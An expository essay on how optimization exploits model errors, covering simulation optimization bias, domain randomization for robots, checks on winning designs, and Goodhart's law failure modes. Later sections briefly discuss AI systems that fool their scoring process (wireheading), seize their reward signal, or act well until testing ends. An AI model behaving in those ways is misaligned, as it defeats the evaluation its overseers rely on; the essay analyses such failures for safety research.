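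The *simulation optimization bias* is the highest score that any policy gets on n randomly drawn simulators, averaged over all possible draws, minus the best true value of any policy. It can never be negative, because the highest score on each draw is at least the score of the truly best policy, and that policy's score averages out to its true value. The bias is zero only if the best policy always gets the top score. This is the optimizer's curse, with noise that comes from the random draw of simulators.

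Suppose floors are equally likely to be slippery or rough, and an engineer can choose among three gaits. Gait A scores 10 on rough floors and 0 on slippery ones, gait B does the reverse, and gait C scores 6 on both. Gait C is best, with a true average of 6 against 5 for the others. If the engineer simulates one random floor, some gait always scores 10, so the highest score has a bias of 4 above gait C's true average. With two random floors, the highest score averages 8 and the bias is 2. The bias falls to 1.5 with three floors and about 0.5 with ten. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected highest score never rises as the number of simulators grows.

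They cannot compute the bias directly, so they use an estimate of the regret to decide when to stop training:

1. Draw some random simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets of simulators. On each set, continue training from the candidate, which gives a reference policy for that set.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the simulators that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and noise, and record how much better the reference does. If the reference does worse, replace it with a better reference or count the difference as zero.
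4. Resample the recorded differences to get an upper confidence limit on their average. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise start again with more simulators.

Each reference policy has an advantage because it trained on the simulators used in the comparison. If training always found the best policy, the estimate would therefore overstate the candidate's regret on average, which is the safer direction of error. In practice, training may get stuck at a mediocre policy. A weak reference makes the candidate look better than it is, and Muratore and colleagues call this the most notable limitation of the method. The method also requires a lot of computation, since every round trains several policies only for comparison.

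Policies trained in simulation were tested on two real machines: a ball-balancer, which tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and a cart-pole, which moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each policy ran 40 times on the ball-balancer and 10 times on the cart-pole, with no further training on the hardware. A policy trained on one simulator with the manufacturer's constants had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines it succeeded in only two of its 40 ball-balancer runs and in none of its cart-pole runs. The policies trained with randomization worked in most runs.

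The paper tentatively attributes the ball-balancer failure to a wrong friction coefficient. On the cart-pole, every policy did worse than in simulation, probably because the simulator did not model wear on a plastic gear. One of the randomized policies came from EPOpt, a method without this stopping rule, so the experiment is better evidence for randomization than for the rule.

The stopping rule also applies only to simulators like those in training. If every random simulator has the same flaw, all the reference policies can exploit it too, and the estimated regret stays small. Muratore and colleagues therefore assume that the real machine lies within the range of randomized simulators, though they say nobody can guarantee this.

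Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, choose that range using the real robot. Their program picks a range, trains a policy in simulation, runs it on the robot and fits a Gaussian process to the real scores to pick the next range. For a swinging pendulum, the program searches over only eight parameters, the mean and variance of two masses and two lengths. The search maximizes real scores, so errors in the simulator cannot inflate them.

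### Two robot designs from 2026

The quadrotor of Arza and colleagues and the brick robots of Nehme and colleagues are recent cases in which a team built what a search had found. All fifteen brick robots that had passed in the first simulator failed on the real course. If those fifteen were a random sample of the designs that passed in that simulator, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than one in five such designs would have worked. The search could easily exploit the simulator's errors because the agents could use friction pins, which the simulator overrated, anywhere in a design.

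The quadrotor is harder to judge. The real drone flew head-on through that one gap 20 times in a row, so its success rate on that task is above 86% with 95% confidence. The simulated rate of 79%, however, covered a range of gap widths, so the flights show that the winning drone works but not how accurate the 79% was. The simulator's known errors, in weight and tilt, probably affected most of the 800 candidate drones similarly, and if so, they had little effect on the ranking.

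### What separates the failures from the successes

In every failure, the model greatly overrated some options that the search could choose. The successful teams prevented this in several ways.

One approach is to use equations that hold over the whole range the search can reach. Euler's method was accurate for slow swimmers but wrong for fast ones, whereas the equations of motion for a ball on a tilting plate hold for any tilt the machine can produce. Such equations are not enough on their own, because the ball-balancing policies that worked and the one that failed came from the same equations and differed only in how the unknown constants were treated.

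Another way to keep an optimizer from exploiting a model's errors is to limit the search to options that cannot reach them. The filter that Wicky and colleagues applied to ProteinMPNN's proposals did this, and the quadrotor search probably did too, because all its candidates were variants of one folding drone. Having few parameters does not necessarily make a search narrow. The game controller had only 1,088 parameters, far fewer than most neural networks, and it still found a way to exploit the model by putting out fireballs.

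The evidence is strongest for randomization, because two studies compared the same model with and without it. Ha and Schmidhuber changed only the temperature, and Muratore and colleagues changed mainly how they chose the physical constants. The other comparisons involve projects that differ in many ways. Randomization can also help outside robotics. Dauparas and colleagues trained ProteinMPNN on protein structures whose atoms they had shifted at random by about 0.02 ångströms. The network became worse at recovering the natural sequence from exact crystal structures but better at recovering it from predicted ones. Dauparas and colleagues suggest that crystal structures keep faint traces of the original sequence, which the network can use in training but a new design doesn't have.

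Feedback probably also helped. Jakobi points out that controllers that continually correct themselves can cope with inaccurate simulators. Most of the successes are controllers of this kind, while a protein or a brick frame cannot adjust once built. But feedback alone doesn't explain the difference, since the policy that failed on the ball-balancer also received sensor readings constantly.

### Two cases that do not fit

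In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi evolved controllers for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors, using a simulator that was roughly right only while the robot walked properly. The simulator was badly wrong when legs collided, pulled against each other or let the belly drag, and the search could easily produce such movements. Jakobi nevertheless reports perfect transfer to the real robot, which suggests that a simulator's equations don't have to be valid over the whole reachable range.

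The way he calculated speed explains why. Each leg contributes the distance it moves, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the closer the leg is to the ground. Suppose that on one side two legs are 80% of the way down and push the robot forwards by 0.1 each, while two others are 20% of the way down and swing back by 0.1. The simulated speed is 2 × 0.08 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.12. In reality, legs in the air don't affect speed. But the controller can raise its simulated speed to 0.16 by lifting the returning legs all the way, which real walking also requires, so the formula gives its highest scores to good gaits even though it is wrong.

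The regret identity implies that errors at bad options do no harm unless they make those options score higher than the good ones. The simulator's equations therefore need to be accurate near the best designs, and elsewhere they only need to avoid overrating designs. This is a weaker condition than accuracy everywhere, but the designer has to know roughly what a good solution looks like before building the simulator. That is easy for walking but may not be for a new protein or an unfamiliar machine.

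The other awkward case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip, without a simulator, as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts. After 5,000 generations, the circuit could perfectly distinguish two signals of different frequencies. But it worked only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. It worked less well when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, which suggests that those parts influenced it through some electromagnetic effect.

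Every score in that search was a real measurement, so there was no error for the chip being tested. There is error only if the true objective is how the circuit works on other chips and at other temperatures. In that case, one chip in one room served as a model of all those conditions, and the search exploited what was unusual about that chip and room. Evolving the circuit on several chips at several temperatures would have been the physical counterpart of domain randomization.

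### Checking a winning design

Before relying on an optimized design, an engineer can check whether it exploits an error in the model. Two of the checks require little more than computing time.

She can rescore the winner in an independent model. The search selected the design for its score in one model, so any error in that score is likely to be large, but a model with unrelated errors is no more likely to overrate this design than any other. Suppose another model also overrates ten of her 10,000 designs, unrelated to model B's ten. The chance that it also overrates model B's winner is then one in a thousand. Wicky and colleagues ran this check with RoseTTAFold2, another structure predictor. It did not confidently predict the structures of most of the original sequences, which failed in the laboratory, but it did for almost all of the redesigned ones. *AlphaDesign*, a later protein-design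 program, similarly scores its designs with both AlphaFold and another predictor, ESMFold.

Agreement between models means less if they share data or assumptions. Two simulators with the same wrong friction constant will both wrongly predict that a design won't slip. Searching for designs that score highly in both models also selects for errors the models share, so it is better to keep the second model out of the search. Even high scores from every model do not replace testing the design. In *Stabilizing Plasmodium falciparum proteins for small molecule drug discovery*, a study of redesigned malaria proteins, AlphaFold2 gave high confidence to every redesign, including those that later did poorly, and no single computed measure could predict which would work best.

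A designer can also test the winning design or policy under small perturbations. A score that depends on a narrow flaw in the model often drops sharply when a length changes by a millimetre or a mass by a few per cent. Muratore and colleagues varied one constant at a time in simulation. When the ball's mass, the friction or the motor delay changed, the policy trained on a single simulator lost more performance than those trained on randomized simulators. The same policy failed on the real machines, so a perturbation test in simulation would have given a warning.

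The sharpest test is to change a setting that has no counterpart in reality, such as the length of the simulator's time step. Halving the step should hardly change the score of a swimmer that would also work in reality. For the fast spring described earlier, it cuts the growth in energy from 170% to 65% per second, which shows that the energy comes from the simulator. But small perturbations miss errors that extend over a wide region. A brick robot that relies on simulated pins five times too strong will still pass in the simulator after any small change to its frame.

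For the remaining check, the engineer builds and measures the winner and 19 designs drawn at random, and compares how much the model overrated each of them. If the search had not favoured overrated designs, the winner would have a one in 20 chance of having the largest error. Model B would almost certainly show no error on the 19 random designs, but it would overrate the winner by 60 points. If all 20 errors were about the same, the error would not have influenced her choice.

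Building random designs is not always worthwhile, since a designer learns little about a working robot from a random pile of bricks. She can instead build a few of the designs the search passed through before reaching the winner. If the model's error grows from the earlier designs to the later ones, the search has been exploiting the model's mistakes, and an earlier design may work better than the winner.

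## Which kinds of Goodhart failure the bounds cover

Searches produced both a swimming creature that gained energy from a simulator's rounding and a circuit that worked on only one chip, but the two failed for different reasons. In a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, divided such failures into four kinds according to how the link between a score and a goal breaks when someone optimizes the score: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) added equations and subtypes in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each kind corresponds to a different condition on the error, and the bounds proved so far handle some of these conditions much better than others.

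### Noise and unfamiliar options

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. In Garrabrant's model the score is the true value plus a random error, so an option with a very high score probably has both a high value and a large error. His example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but the best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well.

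In the optimizer's curse, the error has the same distribution everywhere, so testing random options gives a representative sample of the errors. The search does harm only by selecting the options with the largest errors.

The post calls this kind by far the most benign and also the hardest to avoid, and it recommends choosing the highest score anyway. That is sound for normally distributed noise but not for all noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An option that scores 12 is then almost certainly worth 2, and one that scores −7 is almost certainly worth 3. An estimate based on Bayes' rule correctly favors the option with the lower score. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such estimates are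 often too hard to compute, and that they are reliable only if the prior allows for the way the world really is.

*Extremal* failure happens when options with extreme scores differ from the ordinary options on which people observed the link between score and value. For example, height generally helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. In Garrabrant's model, so few natural options have extremely high scores that those options can have low values while barely affecting the overall correlation.

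We can add numbers to his mathematical example. Suppose score and value both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only combinations of score and value within a distance of 5 from the average are physically possible. This limit removes about one combination in 5,000, so the correlation barely changes. The average value of options with a given score rises to about 2.7 at a score of 3.7, then falls to 2.0 at 4.5 and to 0 at 5, the highest possible score. The typical error is 0.63 over all options but 5 at the top-scoring option.

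Extremal failure is therefore the closest match to optimizing a model that is accurate only on average, because the error is small on the reference distribution and large beyond it. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. They find extremal failure especially worrying because a weak search may give no sign of it. Bayes' rule could help here too, but they doubt that a prior can anticipate the flaws of proposals optimized to score well under that same prior. They discuss quantilizers as a partial remedy.

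Manheim and Garrabrant split the extremal kind in two. In *model insufficiency*, the same relation holds everywhere, but the model is a simplified version of it. Suppose a robot with motor power x is worth 2x − 0.02x² points, and an engineer has tested only powers up to 10. The squared term never exceeds 2 points in that range, so she drops it and uses 2x. At a power of 100, her model predicts 200 points, but the robot is worth nothing. The best power is 50. In a *change of regime*, a different relation holds at extreme values. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

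The distinction matters for testing because precise enough measurements at low power would have revealed the squared term, but no number of readings on calm days shows what the gauge does in a storm. Among the old evolutionary failures, Euler's method is a case of model insufficiency because it leaves out terms that are negligible in slow motion, while the score for the aircraft cable changed regime when the force became too large for the computer's memory.

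### When acting changes the relation

In *causal* failure, score and value are correlated, but raising the score does not raise the value. The value may cause the score, or something else may cause both. Garrabrant's example is someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller.

Suppose the engineer has records of past robots. Those with an expensive motor were all worth 80, those with a cheap one were all worth 50, and her fitted model predicts both values exactly. The motor itself makes no difference. Strong teams buy expensive motors, and their robots are better for other reasons. Her own team builds robots worth 50 with either motor, so when she installs the expensive one, the model predicts 80 and she gets 50. She only chose between two motors, so this did not take an extreme search. If half the recorded robots had the expensive motor, her density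 ratio is 2 and the average error on the records is zero, so the bound Kδ on her disappointment is zero. The bound fails because the model's error on the records is not its error when she chooses the motor herself.

If she had bought one of the recorded robots with an expensive motor, she would have got 80. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the failure goes away when someone picks an existing case with a high score instead of making the score high. An engineer who ranks finished designs in a simulator avoids this failure because her choice doesn't affect how well any of them works.

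Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways an intervention can break the link between goal and score. Someone may act on a shared cause, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skill and two tests that used to agree become less correlated. They may act on an intermediate step between goal and score, or on the score itself, like a teacher who alters grades. Causal failure can occur even when the model was accurate before the intervention. For example, a wind map can be right until someone builds enough windmills to slow the wind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that harmful over-optimization may affect essentially any algorithm deployed in a complex environment that the algorithm modifies.

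*Adversarial* failure involves someone else with a different goal. In Garrabrant's model, the two goals compete for the same resources. If the other party knows which score you optimize, they have a reason to make high scores coincide with what they want. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height.

Model B shows how easily this can make an average error misleading. Suppose a supplier knows the ten designs that the model overrates and makes a large profit on them. A random pool of 100 designs has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one of them. If the supplier chooses the pool, the supplier will include one, and the engineer will pick it. The average error of 0.06 is correct for the list but not for the supplier's pool.

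One of Manheim and Garrabrant's equations describes this case. The engineer's score is the true value plus an error X, and the supplier favours designs for which its own profit multiplied by X is large. Profit and X may be unrelated across all designs, but after the supplier's selection they are correlated among the highest-scoring designs, so the engineer's search for high scores also favours designs that are profitable for the supplier.

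They treat incentives separately and call the result a *cobra effect*, after a story from colonial India that they describe as only supposedly historical. In the story, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. Demski and Garrabrant add that no outside opponent is needed, because a large enough space of possible programs or plans contains some that pursue goals of their own, and a strong search may find one.

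### What a uniform bound would have to include

The proof that regret is at most 2ε uses only the errors at the chosen option and the best one, whatever causes them. The bound therefore covers all four kinds of Goodhart failure if an option includes everything that follows from choosing it. The true value f(x) is then what the engineer gets if she chooses x, once her own actions and other people's reactions have taken effect. If every score is within ε of that value, neither noise nor an unfamiliar region can produce an error larger than ε. A useless motor cannot raise a score by more than 2ε, and the supplier cannot offer a design that is overrated by more than ε.

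| Kind | Condition on the error | Use of an average error measured beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Random and unrelated to the true value | Remains valid, but the search selects the largest errors |
| Extremal | Small on the reference distribution, large beyond it | Gives no information about the options a strong search reaches |
| Causal | Changes when the engineer acts on what the model uses to predict | Doesn't apply to the options she alters |
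| Adversarial | Changes when others respond to the score | Stops applying once they respond |

This is a very strong assumption. The motor model would have to predict the motor's effect in her robot rather than what the motor correlates with in the records, and the wind map would have to be accurate for windmills that nobody has built yet. If there is an opponent, the model would have to stay accurate even when the opponent knows it well and is looking for its mistakes. The model must also be accurate about the best option, which she usually doesn't choose, so part of the assumption usually concerns an outcome that never occurs.

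The bound also implies that if optimizing a score picks an option worth L less than the best one, the score was wrong by at least L/2 at one of those two options. A large loss of any kind therefore proves that no small uniform bound held. Assuming a small uniform bound covers all four kinds of Goodhart failure by ruling out large losses. The difficulty is in showing that the assumption is true.

The bounds don't cover all harm, because regret compares the chosen option only with the best one available. A supplier who withholds all the good designs can therefore hurt the engineer without creating any model error.

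In the comments under *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, David Manheim objected that its bound applies only to the regressional kind, because the post assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversarial pressure. His objection is fair for the causal and adversarial kinds, since the post allows errors only in the reward. It is less convincing for the extremal kind. A reward that is within ε of the truth in every state is also within ε in the states nobody has visited, so the bound applies there too, but nobody has grounds to believe that the reward is that accurate in those states.

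Abram Demski made that point in the same thread. He expected the error to be very high in a few cases, such as *wireheading*, in which a system completely fools the process that scores it. He thought it more realistic to assume a low average error over some distribution, such as the plans people might think up. He noted that a maximizer has no good guarantee under that assumption, but he believed quantilizers do better.

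### Approximation or generalization

People who accept this mathematics still disagree about how much Goodhart's law should worry them. One side stresses that the damage grows slowly when errors are well behaved. With unbiased sub-Gaussian errors, the limit on the expected regret rises only from 5.3σ for a million options to 7.4σ for a trillion. Reducing the model's typical error by 30% would cancel that increase, and whoever can search a million times as many options may also be able to build a better model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when errors follow a bell curve, and *Bounding Goodhart's Law* concludes that strong optimization of an incorrect objective is not always bad.

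For normal distributions, the optimistic case is stronger than the bound suggests. Suppose value and score are jointly normal with correlation r, and the options are independent of each other. The highest of n scores is on average M standard deviations above the mean, and so is the highest of n true values. The option with the highest score has an expected value r × M standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by score therefore achieves, on average, a fraction r of the largest possible gain, however many options there are. With a correlation of 0.9, it achieves 90% of the gain from choosing with a perfect model.

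John Wentworth gave the opposing view in a comment on the post that introduces the paper by Karwowski and colleagues. He wrote that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. He accepted the 2ε argument that a score close to the truth everywhere gives a nearly optimal result. He concluded that the notorious failures, which were nowhere near optimal, must have involved scores that were not even roughly right. He cited the reward for dead snakes, which bore no relation to what the British wanted once people farmed snakes, and Soviet factories that were rewarded for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

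In terms of the calculation above, Wentworth claims that the value of r among ordinary options does not hold under a strong search. Suppose that beyond some point score and value are unrelated bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The error still follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of only 1.4, but r is zero and so is the gain. The best of a million options is worth about 4.9 standard deviations more than the average one, and the engineer loses all of that advantage. The loss still grows slowly with n, but so does the best option's advantage. Light tails do not help here because the error is no longer independent of the value. Their correlation is −0.71, because a score unrelated to the value underrates good options and overrates bad ones.

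Thomas and Kwa prove that a strong search can keep producing gains in value even when some errors are arbitrarily large, so a score does not have to be roughly right everywhere. This weakens Wentworth's slogan as a general statement, but the theorems require errors that are independent of the value, and the errors in the examples he cites are not.

The other reply concerns the angle Karwowski and colleagues use to compare two rewards. Wentworth objected to their assumption that someone knows a limit on this angle. But the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, including those nobody has visited. Two rewards that agree on ordinary snake-catching and disagree about snake farms can therefore have a large angle between them, and a correct limit on the angle would then make the system stop early. However, data on ordinary behaviour cannot supply that limit. Karwowski and colleagues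 concede that finding the angle takes a lot of computation. They suggest alternating between training and collecting more data about the reward, and they recommend their stopping rule mainly where avoiding the failure matters much more than performance.

Most of the failures in the experiments fit Wentworth's description. The game controller exploited states absent from its simulator's training data, and the protein design program moved to sequences unlike any natural ones. The brick robots fit less well, because their simulator overrated the friction pins by the same factor in every design. This wrong constant helped useless robots pass without any change of regime.

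### Does the classification hold up?

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional kind isn't an instance of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, then height is as good a measure among the tallest as it was before, though still imperfect. The post would reserve the name for losses beyond those that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable.

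Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relation between goal and proxy, so whether the regressional kind counts depends on which relation one means. Suppose score and value follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8. Among the top 1% of scores, each extra point of score still predicts 0.8 points of value, as elsewhere, but the correlation is only about 0.38 because the scores are so close together. The critic acknowledges this drop but doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind. The critic seems right if one only has to choose, since the highest score is still the best bet. But the regressional kind is a real problem for forecasting, because the top-scoring option will on average be worth less than its score.

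The same post calls the adversarial kind too broad and suggests dividing it by how someone can get another agent's incentives wrong. The reward's highest point may be in the wrong place, or it may be in the right place while the slopes leading to it are wrong. One of the post's examples is a tax of 10% on incomes up to some limit and 15% on the whole of any higher income. With a limit of $50,000, a person who earns exactly that keeps $45,000, and would have to earn about $52,900 to keep as much at the higher rate. In another example, an agent learning to cross a room could end a run without penalty by leaving the area. Negative rewards were common and positive ones hard to reach, so it learned to leave at once. Wrong slopes affect a different part of the regret bound, the shortfall s of a search that stops before it reaches the model's maximum, and they can trap a search even when ε is small.

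In his reply, Manheim agreed that the adversarial kind was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also reported that a later paper of his had concluded that all failures among several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His paper with Garrabrant had already suggested this, since it describes adversaries as causing harm by making regressional, extremal or causal effects worse. On this view, the error can cause failure in three ways, and "adversarial" describes who brings them about, so a uniform bound needs no separate argument for opponents.

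The boundaries between the other kinds are also blurry. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the same mistake about causes can produce a causal failure if someone intervenes and an extremal one if they only select. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure how to classify a system that takes control of its own reward signal. It could be extremal, since the very highest scores tend to come from such takeovers, or causal, since intervening breaks the link between reward and behaviour, or possibly a fifth kind. Majka and El-Mhamdi write that the classification separates cases without fully formalizing the problem. Their own strong, weak and benign forms describe outcomes instead of mechanisms, and which outcome occurs depends heavily on the tails of the error distribution, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also stresses.

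### Do the kinds appear in order?

Demski and Garrabrant claim that, roughly, the four kinds start to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They therefore warn that someone who has dealt with the early kinds should not assume the later ones are solved. An adversary has reason to behave well until testing is over, and one that the search itself produces won't exist until the search is powerful enough.

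The best measurements are consistent with this order but only partly test it. Gao and colleagues link the loss present from the start of optimization to regressional failure, and they expect the later fall in true value to be mainly extremal. They saw no adversarial failure and thought their models were too weak for it. But they inferred the kinds of failure from the shape of the curves and did not test for each separately. They also expect causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their data, so the experiment cannot show which of the two comes first.

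Outside opponents can succeed even when the search is weak. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an agent who knows the score can take over the selection with only weak pressure of its own. The supplier, for example, needed to add only one design to the pool. The order is more plausible for adversaries that arise inside the search than for people who have read the scoring rules.

If the order does hold, the remedies for extremal and adversarial failure also conflict. Garrabrant recommends quantilization and similar limits against the extremal kind, so that the search stays among familiar options. Against the adversarial kind he suggests keeping the score secret, which he thinks is unlikely to work against a superintelligent opponent. His only other idea is to choose a very simple score and optimize it so hard that adversaries have little or no control over which option wins. If the score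 for a Mars mission were speed of arrival, for example, a plan with a hidden purpose would lose to a faster plan without one. He stresses that this is not a good approach, partly because it can cause extremal failure, since the fastest trip would probably involve an acceleration that no passenger could survive.
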